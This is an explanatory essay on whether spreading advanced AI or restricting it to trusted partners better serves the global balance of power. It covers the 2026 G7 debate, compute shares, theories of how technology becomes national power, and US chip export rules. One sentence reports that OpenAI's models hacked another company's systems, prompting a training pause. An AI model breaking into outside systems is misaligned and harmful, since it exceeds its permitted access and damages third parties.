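# Spreading advanced AI or keeping it among trusted partners: which better serves the global balance of power

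## What can be shared, and what "balance of power" means

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, make the most capable AI systems, and governments disagree over who else should have them. Some want the technology to reach most of the world, others would keep it among approved countries, and a growing number want to stop depending on anyone else's. The dispute came before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, at their summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. Three days before it opened, the US Commerce Department had directed the American company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. At the opening dinner, several delegations suggested to the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that Washington could approve "trusted partners" who would still get the models, according to The Next Web's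 *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. These partners could be countries or companies, a diplomatic source said in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be cut off at any moment, as Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Frontier models (the most capable at a given time) must not reach authoritarian regimes, Macron (2026) said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, but the answer "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, instead saw the cutoff as a reason to "build out and diversify", according to Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*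 (2026). The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) contains no trusted-partner scheme. On frontier AI, the leaders mostly ask finance ministers, central bankers and cyber experts to continue their discussions.

### The five layers of the AI stack

"Access to AI" can mean anything from a power contract to a chatbot subscription, so it helps to take the thing apart. The usual scheme comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang (2026), in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, puts energy at the bottom, because a model uses electricity every time it produces an answer. Next come the chips, processors that do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. Data centres supply the land, cooling, power delivery and networking that make tens of thousands of chips work as one machine. On those machines run the models, which may handle language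 but also proteins, physics or the movements of a robot. Applications sit on top: the legal assistant, the drug-discovery tool, the self-driving car. Together the layers make up the AI stack, and an application needs every layer beneath it. (Huang also predicts that "every nation will build it". Huang sells the equipment, and the description is sound whether or not the forecast is.)

Five layers are a simplification. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count 14 layers and 137 separate elements, and they record each country's place both by where companies have their headquarters and by where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips for foreign firms. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind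 of link shows that the government controls anything. A country can host a very large data centre, for example, and have little say over who uses it.

Some layers also contain a chokepoint, a part of the stack with so few suppliers that one of them can stop everyone downstream. Chip fabrication is the clearest example. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field. Most plans for a "national" data centre therefore depend on the same few factories.

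### What a supplier can take back

Suppliers share AI in four main ways, and these differ most in what happens when the supplier has a change of heart.

A chip sale is easy to stop before delivery but hard to undo afterward. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about a quarter of the number the companies had asked to sell. As of 11 May, none of them had shipped, according to congressional figures in the Russian trade report *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026), and Nvidia has since stopped sending its H200 chip to China. After delivery, the seller's remaining leverage comes mostly from its control over future supplies, including next-generation chips, spare parts and whatever the buyer needs to expand.

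A customer who rents compute (the computing power used to train and run models) uses someone else's chips over a network, and the owner can end the lease. In early November 2026 the American cloud company Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to China's Tencent after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The owner's government can also intervene. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more compute than a small cluster, roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But neither the owner nor the government can undo work the customer has already done, so a company that finished training a model in October still has it.

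With API access, the customer sends requests over the internet to a model that stays on its owner's computers. This is the easiest form of sharing to withdraw, but withdrawal can be crude. After the June order, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not separate foreigners from Americans on a shared cloud service, The Next Web reported. Early access for testing is just as fragile, and a request may be enough to end it. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the administration had reversed itself by mid-October.

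Handing over model weights is, for practical purposes, final. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run, copy and alter the model. A company that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone may download, cannot recall it, though it can decline to publish the next version. A private transfer to a single customer gives the developer more control than open release but less than API access. The contract can set conditions, but enforcing them takes a lawsuit, whereas the developer can shut off API access itself. The Canadian developer Cohere makes a selling point of private transfers. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, offered G7 governments partnerships that guarantee "ownership of models, data, and local compute", Associated Press reported.

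This ranking is complicated by the fact that a permanent form of access may depend on a revocable one. For example, a ministry that runs an open-weight model on rented foreign chips can keep the weights permanently, but the chip provider can cut off the service. Revocability also affects suppliers and buyers differently. Suppliers are willing to share a dangerous model only because they can revoke access, but Macron thinks nobody would buy a model on those terms.

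### Three positions, and how governments mix them

Wide diffusion is the view that advanced AI should spread to most countries, through exports, cheap API access or published weights. Some supporters think that nobody can dominate with a technology that everyone has. Others want the world to run on their own country's AI stack, because customers bring revenue and influence. Segal writes from the second position in *The AI Balance of Power*, warning that if Washington politicises its relationship with AI companies, foreign partners will mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly.

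Restriction to trusted partners means that approved countries or organisations receive what others do not. The effect depends on who is approved. Macron would include the democracies. The June order included only American nationals, which excluded every US ally.

The third course is domestic or pooled building, in which a country makes its own layers of the stack or shares the work with others so that no foreign government can cut it off. Here too, proposals differ in their aims. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment, discusses a "third stack" that middle powers (countries with real economic or technical weight but no lead in frontier models) could assemble from open models and varied hardware as an alternative to the American and Chinese stacks. The memo is skeptical because the countries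 would have to agree on standards and pool their purchasing, and Washington might draw them away one by one with bilateral deals. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also calls for countries to pool geography, power and capital, but with the United States inside the pool and China outside it.

Hardly any government follows only one of these courses. In January 2026 the United States began to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips up to the level of the H200 (Institute for Progress, 2026). In June it cut its allies off from Anthropic's best models. For part of that month, a Chinese company could therefore apply to buy advanced American chips while a French hospital could not use Fable 5. Washington has also launched a coalition, Pax Silica, to ease its access to rare earth minerals, which China restricts. Beijing answered with a World Artificial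 Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*. Also in June, the European Union asked for access to Mythos and proposed laws to reduce its reliance on American technology. The two efforts can go together. The Stanford memo expects most countries to combine assured access to foreign models with some capacity of their own, in case the assurance fails.

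### Three tests of "serving the balance of power"

People on every side of this argument say they care about the balance of power, and they mean at least three things by it.

In the traditional sense, power is balanced when no state or bloc can impose its will on all the others, so dominance by an ally is also an imbalance. Segal calls the AI world bipolar, dominated by the United States and China, and says middle powers hope to make it multipolar. Companies also affect the balance because, as Segal points out, the big AI firms could cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

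American officials more often use "balance of power" to mean that their own side should stay ahead. "We have to stay ahead because if we get behind, nothing else matters," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of China, in IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write of the global balance of power and then of a narrow window for democracies to pull ahead, which is an argument for an imbalance that favors democracies. They hold that if authoritarian states led in AI, they would use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad, and would be more likely to hide failures until one became a catastrophe. Someone who accepts this may prefer that power be unevenly distributed.

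The third meaning is about whether the gains and bargaining power are spread widely enough to reach those outside the race. According to the Stanford memo, debates about AI sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies focus mainly on dependency, foreigners extracting the value, and subordination to larger states. These countries look for something to bargain with, such as minerals, cheap energy, a large market or valuable local data. The memo adds that a country may be able to threaten to withhold such an asset only once, because the providers will then find another source.

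The tests can give different results for the same policy, as they do for the November rule on rented chips. The rule does well at keeping the United States ahead. ChinaTalk estimates that it would gain the country about six months of lead in compute if officials enforce it. It does badly at preventing domination by any one state, at least on current figures, because it holds back the only country close to the leader. It does even worse at spreading bargaining power. It requires a licence to ship any advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. A supplier therefore needs Washington's permission to equip a Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia, but not an American company's.

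### How compute, investment and models are divided

The most quoted estimate gives the United States 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 machines, and the research group Epoch AI gives the same split as of May 2025. Epoch AI's regularly updated data collection, *Geopolitics of AI*, has a newer estimate from October 2026 that tracks chips through customs records. It puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in the rest of the world.

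These two estimates measure different things, so the step from 15% to 10% does not prove that China's share fell. The trend within the newer series is better evidence. The United States took 60–63% of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, then 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, as the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage* reports from Epoch's data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but weaker ones. (Bessent has given the American share for 2025 as 50%, which is hard to square with either estimate.)

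Companies can use chips located in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad. If that is right, China's share rises from 10% by location to roughly 12 or 13% by use, though this calculation combines two groups' models. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. America's allies have very little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

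Private investment is even more lopsided. The Next Web (2026), citing the AI Index, reports that it came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025. Stanford HAI notes that the Chinese figure understates total effort because it excludes large state funds. *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, raised $217 billion between them in the first nine months of 2026. That is about 17 times China's private total for all of 2025.

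The American lead is narrower in models. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models released by American organisations in 2025, 30 by Chinese ones and 5 by South Korean ones, though many of these were well short of the frontier. According to an Institute for Progress study, which ServerNews summarised in October 2026 in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The institute attributes this partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs and so get some of the benefit of another developer's compute.

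## How a lead in AI becomes national power

There are two main accounts of how AI makes a country powerful. In the first, power comes from having the best model, because the leader gets new weapons, cyber tools and faster research before other countries do. In the second, power comes from adoption, the productive use of AI throughout an economy and government, so the country that invents a technology may gain less from it than a country that uses it better. People who believe the first account tend to want to restrict access to frontier models, while people who believe the second have less reason to fear sharing them, though they still have some.

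### Power from holding the best model

A lead in AI first becomes national power through military advantage. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), lists three ways in which advanced AI might give a decisive advantage: better strategy, cyberattacks, and "second-strike prevention", or stopping an enemy's nuclear forces from retaliating. For example, a model that finds a flaw in widely used software lets its holder break into systems that run the software until someone fixes the flaw. Once the defenders have an equally good model, they can find the same flaws, so the advantage lasts about as long as the lead. Models can already break into outside systems. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in early September 2026 OpenAI disclosed it had paused some training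 after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another company.

The second step is research. If the best model is also the best AI researcher, the leader can use it to build the next one sooner, and the next after that. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, describes an extreme case in which the lead keeps growing this way until catching up becomes effectively impossible, though it does not treat this case as the likely one. (Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government.) The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic has sketched a similar scenario, in which AI improves itself and only compute limits the pace. AI running on chips would then do the work of researchers, and the United States, with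 most of the world's AI compute, would have by far the most research capacity.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic rated its own work on a scale that Epoch AI devised, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

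Claude's research judgement has improved too. Anthropic tested how Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and Claude matched the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems also went from about 20% to the top of the scale in fifteen months on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data.

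The share of work that AI does is a different thing from the speed of the whole, however, and it is speed that a compounding lead needs. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026). Simple arithmetic suggests why the two can differ so much. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else went at the old pace. Research would then run only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would still take as long as before. (Claude speeds up much of that remainder as well, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.)

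Faster research does not automatically make a lead grow, either. In an invented example, a follower starts six months behind, and AI then lets the leader do eighteen months' worth of research in a year. If the follower gets no such help, it will be a year behind by the end of that year. But if it gets the same help as soon as its own models reach the same level, six months later, it stays six months behind indefinitely. The leader now makes nine months' worth of progress at the old pace in those six months, so the gap in ability widens even though the gap in time does not. For the gap in time to widen as well, something has to stop the follower from repeating the leader's steps at the leader's speed, and the obvious candidate is a shortage of compute.

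So far, there is little sign of a self-reinforcing lead between countries. In July 2025 Leicht put the leading open-source developers, such as China's DeepSeek, roughly half a year behind the frontier. A more recent Institute for Progress estimate puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind, which is hardly longer, despite the American advantage in compute. The two estimates cover different sets of models, but a self-reinforcing lead ought to have grown by more than that. It is still early, however, as AI led almost none of Anthropic's research before February 2026. Comparisons of released models also miss whatever developers have not released.

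The main objection to the first account is that followers can copy the leader. They keep up partly through distillation, which requires access to the leader's model. A government that expects the lead to compound therefore has a reason to restrict even ordinary API access, whether or not it fears that customers will misuse the model.

A second objection is that a rival whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack can still deter a country with much better AI, unless the AI can find and disable those weapons. Specialists disagree about whether it could. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection on AI that could match people across most intellectual work, asks whether such systems would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. The second outcome would be bad for almost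 everyone, because being first would be worth less and spreading AI would be more dangerous.

### Ding's case for adoption

The main historical argument for the second account comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding studies general-purpose technologies: those that keep improving, find uses in most industries, and prompt further inventions wherever people apply them. Electricity is the standard example. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that such technologies shift power through long, wide use, and that the country which uses one most widely gains more than the country which invents it. (Ding's word for this is "diffusion", but it means spread within an economy, not between countries.)

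Ding thinks a general-purpose technology does little for national productivity until firms have reorganised around it. This contradicts an older theory, in which the gains come early and a country rises by dominating the fastest-growing new industries and collecting the profits while its monopoly lasts. In *Diffuse and Democratize*, Masoud (2026) summarises Ding's work and points out that electricity transformed American productivity only decades after the invention of the dynamo, once factories had changed their layouts and workers had retrained. Such reorganising takes large numbers of competent, unremarkable engineers. Ding therefore looks less at a country's star scientists than at its "skill infrastructure", the schools, training schemes and professional bodies that produce ordinary engineers and teach them common methods.

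Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) describes how Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions, using evidence from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In the first, Britain pulled ahead of its European rivals. Ding attributes this more to the gradual mechanisation of many trades than to the familiar explanation, Britain's dominance of cotton and other new industries. Britain had many mechanics and machine-makers to carry out this mechanisation, while France had superb elite engineering schools but fewer people with practical skills.

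The second case is the strongest evidence against the older theory. In the decades before the First World War, Germany dominated synthetic dyes and was a leader in the most science-intensive new industries. Under that theory, it should have become the top economic power, but the United States did. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable-parts manufacturing, which spread from one American industry to the next, and the technical colleges that trained many mechanical engineers.

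The third case is Japan's failure to overtake the United States. By the 1980s Japan had taken much of the world market in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to pull ahead. But American firms put computers to use across a wider range of industries, helped by universities that had expanded the teaching of computer science and software engineering.

In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (RAND, 2025), Ding applies this to the present, arguing that Washington is focused on reaching artificial general intelligence quickly when it should be preparing for the long process of adoption. In his book, Ding judges that the United States is currently better placed than China to develop the necessary skills, but concedes that forecasts about technology are speculative.

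Ding's theory rests on only three cases, and historians can dispute each one. Even if it is right, it doesn't follow that a leader should share its technology abroad. Ding's mechanism works inside a country, and a government could in principle spread AI through its own hospitals and factories while denying it to everyone else. The theory supports sharing mainly by suggesting that the leader gives up less, since another country won't gain much from the same model without the skills to apply it. Sharing is riskier when the other country has those skills, because it may gain more than the inventor did, roughly as the United States did relative to Britain.

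Adoption at home does not by itself explain influence abroad, but *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* (Muhaj and Kennedy, 2026) offers an explanation. Muhaj and Kennedy argue that most customers do not need the most capable model, so the frontier is a premium market with few buyers. A supplier of cheaper systems can win the much larger market below it, and once governments and developers have built around those systems, switching becomes expensive. They add that broad export controls weaken over time, because customers look for substitutes and competitors build them. This argument plausibly explains market share but is less convincing about power, since a customer who fears a cutoff can keep a second supplier, as several G7 governments were already discussing in June.

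### Horowitz on why some militaries adopt

Armed forces have the same trouble turning inventions into strength. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses adoption-capacity theory to explain which ones succeed. He argues that once other countries have seen a military innovation, who adopts it depends mostly on financial intensity, the money it requires, and organisational capital, a force's capacity to change how it works. Organisational capital matters most when an innovation alters the force's main task or threatens the standing of the people who run it.

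The aircraft carrier requires a great deal of both. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at using battleships, it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield, which transformed naval war. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy those two navies and failed. Most other countries never tried and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers.

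Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require much less reorganisation, and even a crude one is powerful. They therefore widened the gap between the major powers and the rest, and many countries that could have built them chose to rely on the United States for protection. Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs little money but requires a group to reorganise extensively. Established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

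Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, then applied the theory to AI. If military AI draws on commercial technology, it should spread quickly, because companies everywhere have a reason to copy it, and being first will bring only a short advantage. Military power will then depend on how well each force uses the technology they all have. In 1940 Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had worked out how to combine them. If the most important uses have no civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, they will be harder to copy, and the first country to adopt them will stay ahead for longer. Very high computing costs would also favour rich countries.

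In 2026, companies build frontier models for commercial customers, which speeds the models' spread, but training one takes more compute than most countries possess. Running a finished model takes far less, so a military that cannot train a frontier model may still be able to use one if someone supplies it.

Horowitz thinks the leading power is most at risk of adopting AI badly, since it has the most invested in the old way of fighting. The American record up to 2018 gives this some support. The Pentagon readily adopted software for analysing drone video, which didn't threaten senior leaders' jobs. But the Navy passed over an armed drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, and instead funded a refuelling drone to support piloted jets.

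The theory has two weak points. Horowitz acknowledges the first, that it is hard to measure whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried, so talk of an "open" military culture can become circular. The second, which is more important here, comes from the nuclear case, where possession mattered far more than skilful use. If advanced AI turns out to be expensive to build and easy to use, Horowitz's own theory supports the best-model account. That is probably not true of AI for battlefield command, but it may be true of AI for offensive hacking, because a small intelligence unit could direct a frontier model at an enemy's networks without changing how the army fights.

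### Does automated research break the pattern?

Ding and Horowitz both reason from history, but AI differs from steam engines and aircraft carriers in ways that might make that history a poor guide.

Unlike steam engines or electricity, AI may help develop its own successors and do some of the skilled work needed to adopt it. If it speeds up research enough, the leader could move to the next generation of technology before anyone has finished adopting the current one. AI agents can also do a growing share of an engineer's work, so a country short of engineers might rent agents through an API. Ding's skill infrastructure would then matter less, and access to the best model would matter more.

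AI is also easier to withhold than steam technology was. Britain tried to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating during the Industrial Revolution but largely failed, and their knowledge left with them. Masoud, who recounts this, draws from Ding's work the lesson that no great power has ever monopolised a general-purpose technology. Anthropic, however, could switch off two frontier models for the entire world in June. Even so, distillation now spreads some AI capabilities, much as the emigrating engineers spread knowledge of steam.

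On present evidence, automated research has weakened the historical pattern but not ended it. Anthropic is about as favourable a setting for adoption as there could be, because its AI specialists use the company's own best models on work done almost entirely on computers. AI plays a substantial part in more than 90% of that work, yet the company doesn't think its research is going twice as fast. A tax office or an army will surely find adoption harder. Horowitz doubted in 2018 that any country would get so far ahead in artificial general intelligence that it could consolidate its gains before others caught up, and the half-year lag is consistent with that. But that doubt deserves less weight now, because Horowitz discussed the subject only briefly, when experts disagreed about whether such AI might be centuries away, and cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected AI to be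 able to write a best-selling book by 2049. If research at the leading companies became several times faster and the lag began to grow, the evidence would favour the best-model account.

### When each account favours sharing

Leicht connects these disputes to policy by asking whether AI's value is mainly military or mainly economic, and whether the gap between the best models and the fast followers lasts.

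If the value of a lead in AI is mainly military and the gap lasts, secrecy benefits the leader, which gives up some sales but keeps its advantage. If the value is mainly economic, a lead is worth little until companies put the technology to use, and Leicht adds that the leader would ideally spread it to its allies' economies too. Strict security hinders this adoption. If followers can reproduce the best model within months and make it widely available, guarding it achieves little in either case.

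The mixed cases are harder to judge. If the value is military but the gap is short, withholding a model delays rivals by only a few months, though that could be worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair their software. If the value is economic and the gap is long, the leader can sell access on its own terms, and buyers have to accept them. A single model may also have both kinds of value, because it can write one company's software and find security holes in someone else's.

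Leicht also points out that if misuse of freely available models became bad enough, even China might stop publishing models close to the frontier, which would widen the gap between the best models and the ones anyone can download.

If advanced AI is shared only among trusted partners, middle powers need a patron, and must show that they are indispensable to its supply chains and can protect its secrets. If AI is traded openly, they mostly need something to sell so that they can afford chips and models. Leicht thinks they do worst if the superpowers choose differently, with the United States restricting its models and China offering cheap ones to everyone. Choosing China would then save money at first, but might be a serious mistake if the American models later became essential to security.

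### A worked example of sharing with an ally

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a leader has 100 units of AI power, an ally has 60 and a rival has 80. The leader and its ally form a coalition with 160 of the 240 units. The leader then shares technology that raises the ally's power by 20%, to 72. The outcome depends on how much of that 20% gain leaks to the rival.

| Invented case | Leader | Ally | Rival | Coalition's share | Leader's own share |
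|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 60 | 80 | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Sharing, no leak | 100 | 72 | 80 | 68.3% | 39.7% |
| Sharing, rival gets 37.5% of the gain | 100 | 72 | 86 | 66.7% | 38.8% |
| Sharing, rival gets all of the gain | 100 | 72 | 96 | 64.2% | 37.3% |

With no leak, the coalition gains about a point and a half and the leader loses two. An American official who wants the democracies ahead would call this a success, but one who wants the United States ahead might not. The coalition breaks even when the rival obtains 37.5% of the ally's gain, that is, when the rival grows by 7.5%. This threshold equals the ally's share of the coalition's original power, 60 out of 160, and does not depend on the size of the gain. The coalition can therefore tolerate less leakage with a smaller ally. If the ally had 20 units, the threshold would be about 17%.

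The last row leaves the smallest gap between the leader and the rival, though it looks worst for the coalition. Someone who fears domination by any single state and doubts that the ally would always side with the leader might like it best.

The sums also assume one of the two accounts, that power comes from adoption. In that case it makes sense to add the ally's power to the leader's, because two productive economies are stronger than one. If power comes from the best model instead, the coalition is only as strong as that model. Sharing then adds nothing to the coalition's 100 units, and a full leak cuts the lead over the rival from 20 units to 4.

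### Planning for eight futures

Since nobody knows which account will hold, Sullivan and Feldman propose planning for several possibilities. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence (AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself) or level off for a while, with uneven abilities. They also ask whether catching up with a breakthrough is easy or hard, and whether China is racing to the frontier or prefers to imitate and sell. The answers combine into eight possible worlds, and their advice on sharing AI varies a good deal from one world to another.

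| World | Super-intelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | What Sullivan and Feldman suggest about sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten export controls as far as officials can enforce them; guard weights and data centres |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Give allies and partners secure access, selectively |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Prepare for attacks; work with allies and China to keep AI from rogue states and groups |
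| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences or block others; spread democratic systems before China fills the market |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Export widely and early, while keeping controls that slow China |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Welcome partners, but keep the critical parts at home and don't rush |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Publish or widely license safe versions; pay for AI projects abroad |
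| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

The case for withholding technology is strongest in World 1, where all the assumptions of the best-model account are true. Without superintelligence, the case for exports is stronger, especially where copying is easy. Even though copying is also easy in World 3, the technology there is extremely dangerous, so the priority is to keep it from terrorists and rogue governments. Export controls can still help gain time in that world, unless China has its own supply of good chips.

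The scheme is of limited use outside Washington because it is designed to secure American advantage, the second of the three meanings of "balance of power". It also treats China as the only competitor whose choices change the plan. Sullivan and Feldman admit that many other countries would be uneasy in World 2, where the United States is alone at the top. A French or Indian planner would want to add a fourth question about whether the United States can be trusted to keep supplying its friends.

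The world of late 2026 does not fit neatly into any of the eight boxes. Researchers copy models quickly, but chips and data centres are much harder to reproduce, and Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that ease of copying may differ by layer. China's intentions are also mixed. It trains models that are months from the frontier. But HBS AI Institute's *Future Proof with AI* describes work by Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen, who find that China treats AI largely as an input to factories, robots and logistics, which is much closer to Ding's marathon than to a sprint.

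Policy also affects which world comes about, since export controls can make catching up harder and signs of an approaching breakthrough could push China into a race. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to plan for the world they think most likely, check how each policy would fare in the dangerous ones, and know which policies they could reverse if their judgment proved wrong. By that last standard, sharing a model through an API is more cautious than publishing its weights, which cannot be recalled.

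## Limiting which countries get AI chips

A government that wants to hold back part of the AI stack usually starts with chips. A few companies make them, and customs officers can count them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them running for months, so a buyer who can get only a few hundred is out of the race. Weights are much harder to contain, because a thief who copies them once can send them anywhere in the world at almost no cost. Officials drew on this contrast in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the American attempt to decide how many AI chips most of the world's countries could have. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, the laws under which goods or technology may leave the country only with permission.)

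The United States has a lot of leverage over the supply of AI chips. It and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the equipment and software for making them, according to the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a bill from April. The US government also claims the right to license sales of advanced AI chips made abroad with American technology, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if the chips never enter the United States. It first used this power against China's AI industry in October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to more countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate.

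US rules measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, doubled and then multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 990 × 8. National Law Review (2026) gives the exact figure as 15,832 and puts the newer B300 at 54,000. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more counts as advanced, as do some weaker chips with high performance for their area. TPP doesn't account for memory, so the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 even though its faster memory makes it better at running large models.

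### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier restrictions had targeted adversaries, but this rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. It relaxed the requirement for some countries more than others. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

Eighteen partners could import chips almost freely: twelve countries in western and northern Europe, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies there needed no licence once they had certified, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders. The existing near-ban stayed in place for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

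Every other country, including Poland, India and Brazil, fell into a middle tier. Each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. The bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards, though a country could double its cap by giving Washington satisfactory security assurances.

There were two ways around the cap. One was to order little. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and since the bureau counted only licensed chips toward the cap, these orders did not use it up. The other was to become an approved operator, by agreeing to security requirements and going through a long application. The limits for approved operators depended on where they had their headquarters:

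- A company from the United States or one of the 18 partners could build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group. However, it could put no more than 25% of its AI compute outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home.
- A company from the middle tier had a separate limit for each country it operated in. The limit began at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to 5.06 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000.

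By 2027, a single approved company in India could have had more than six times as many chips as the cap allowed for all of India's licensed buyers combined. The caps served more to push a country's companies into accepting American security conditions than to limit its total compute, and the bureau said openly that this was its intent. The bureau set the limits for approved middle-tier companies so that their clusters would stay about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

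The rule also restricted the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could hold such weights in most of the world if they met security conditions, while other companies could expect to be refused permission. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because anyone could already download a better model for free. It put no new limits on API access, so a company in Warsaw or Jakarta could still have used the best American models without holding their weights or the chips to train a rival.

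### The case for the rule, and the objections

Officials thought that sending chips abroad always risked theft or resale, even when the buyer was in an allied country. But they also thought that most people would not benefit from AI unless companies outside the United States could get plenty of chips, and that American developers would need data centres abroad. Their compromise was to let the technology spread in stages, so that governments could study the dangers of each generation before it went everywhere.

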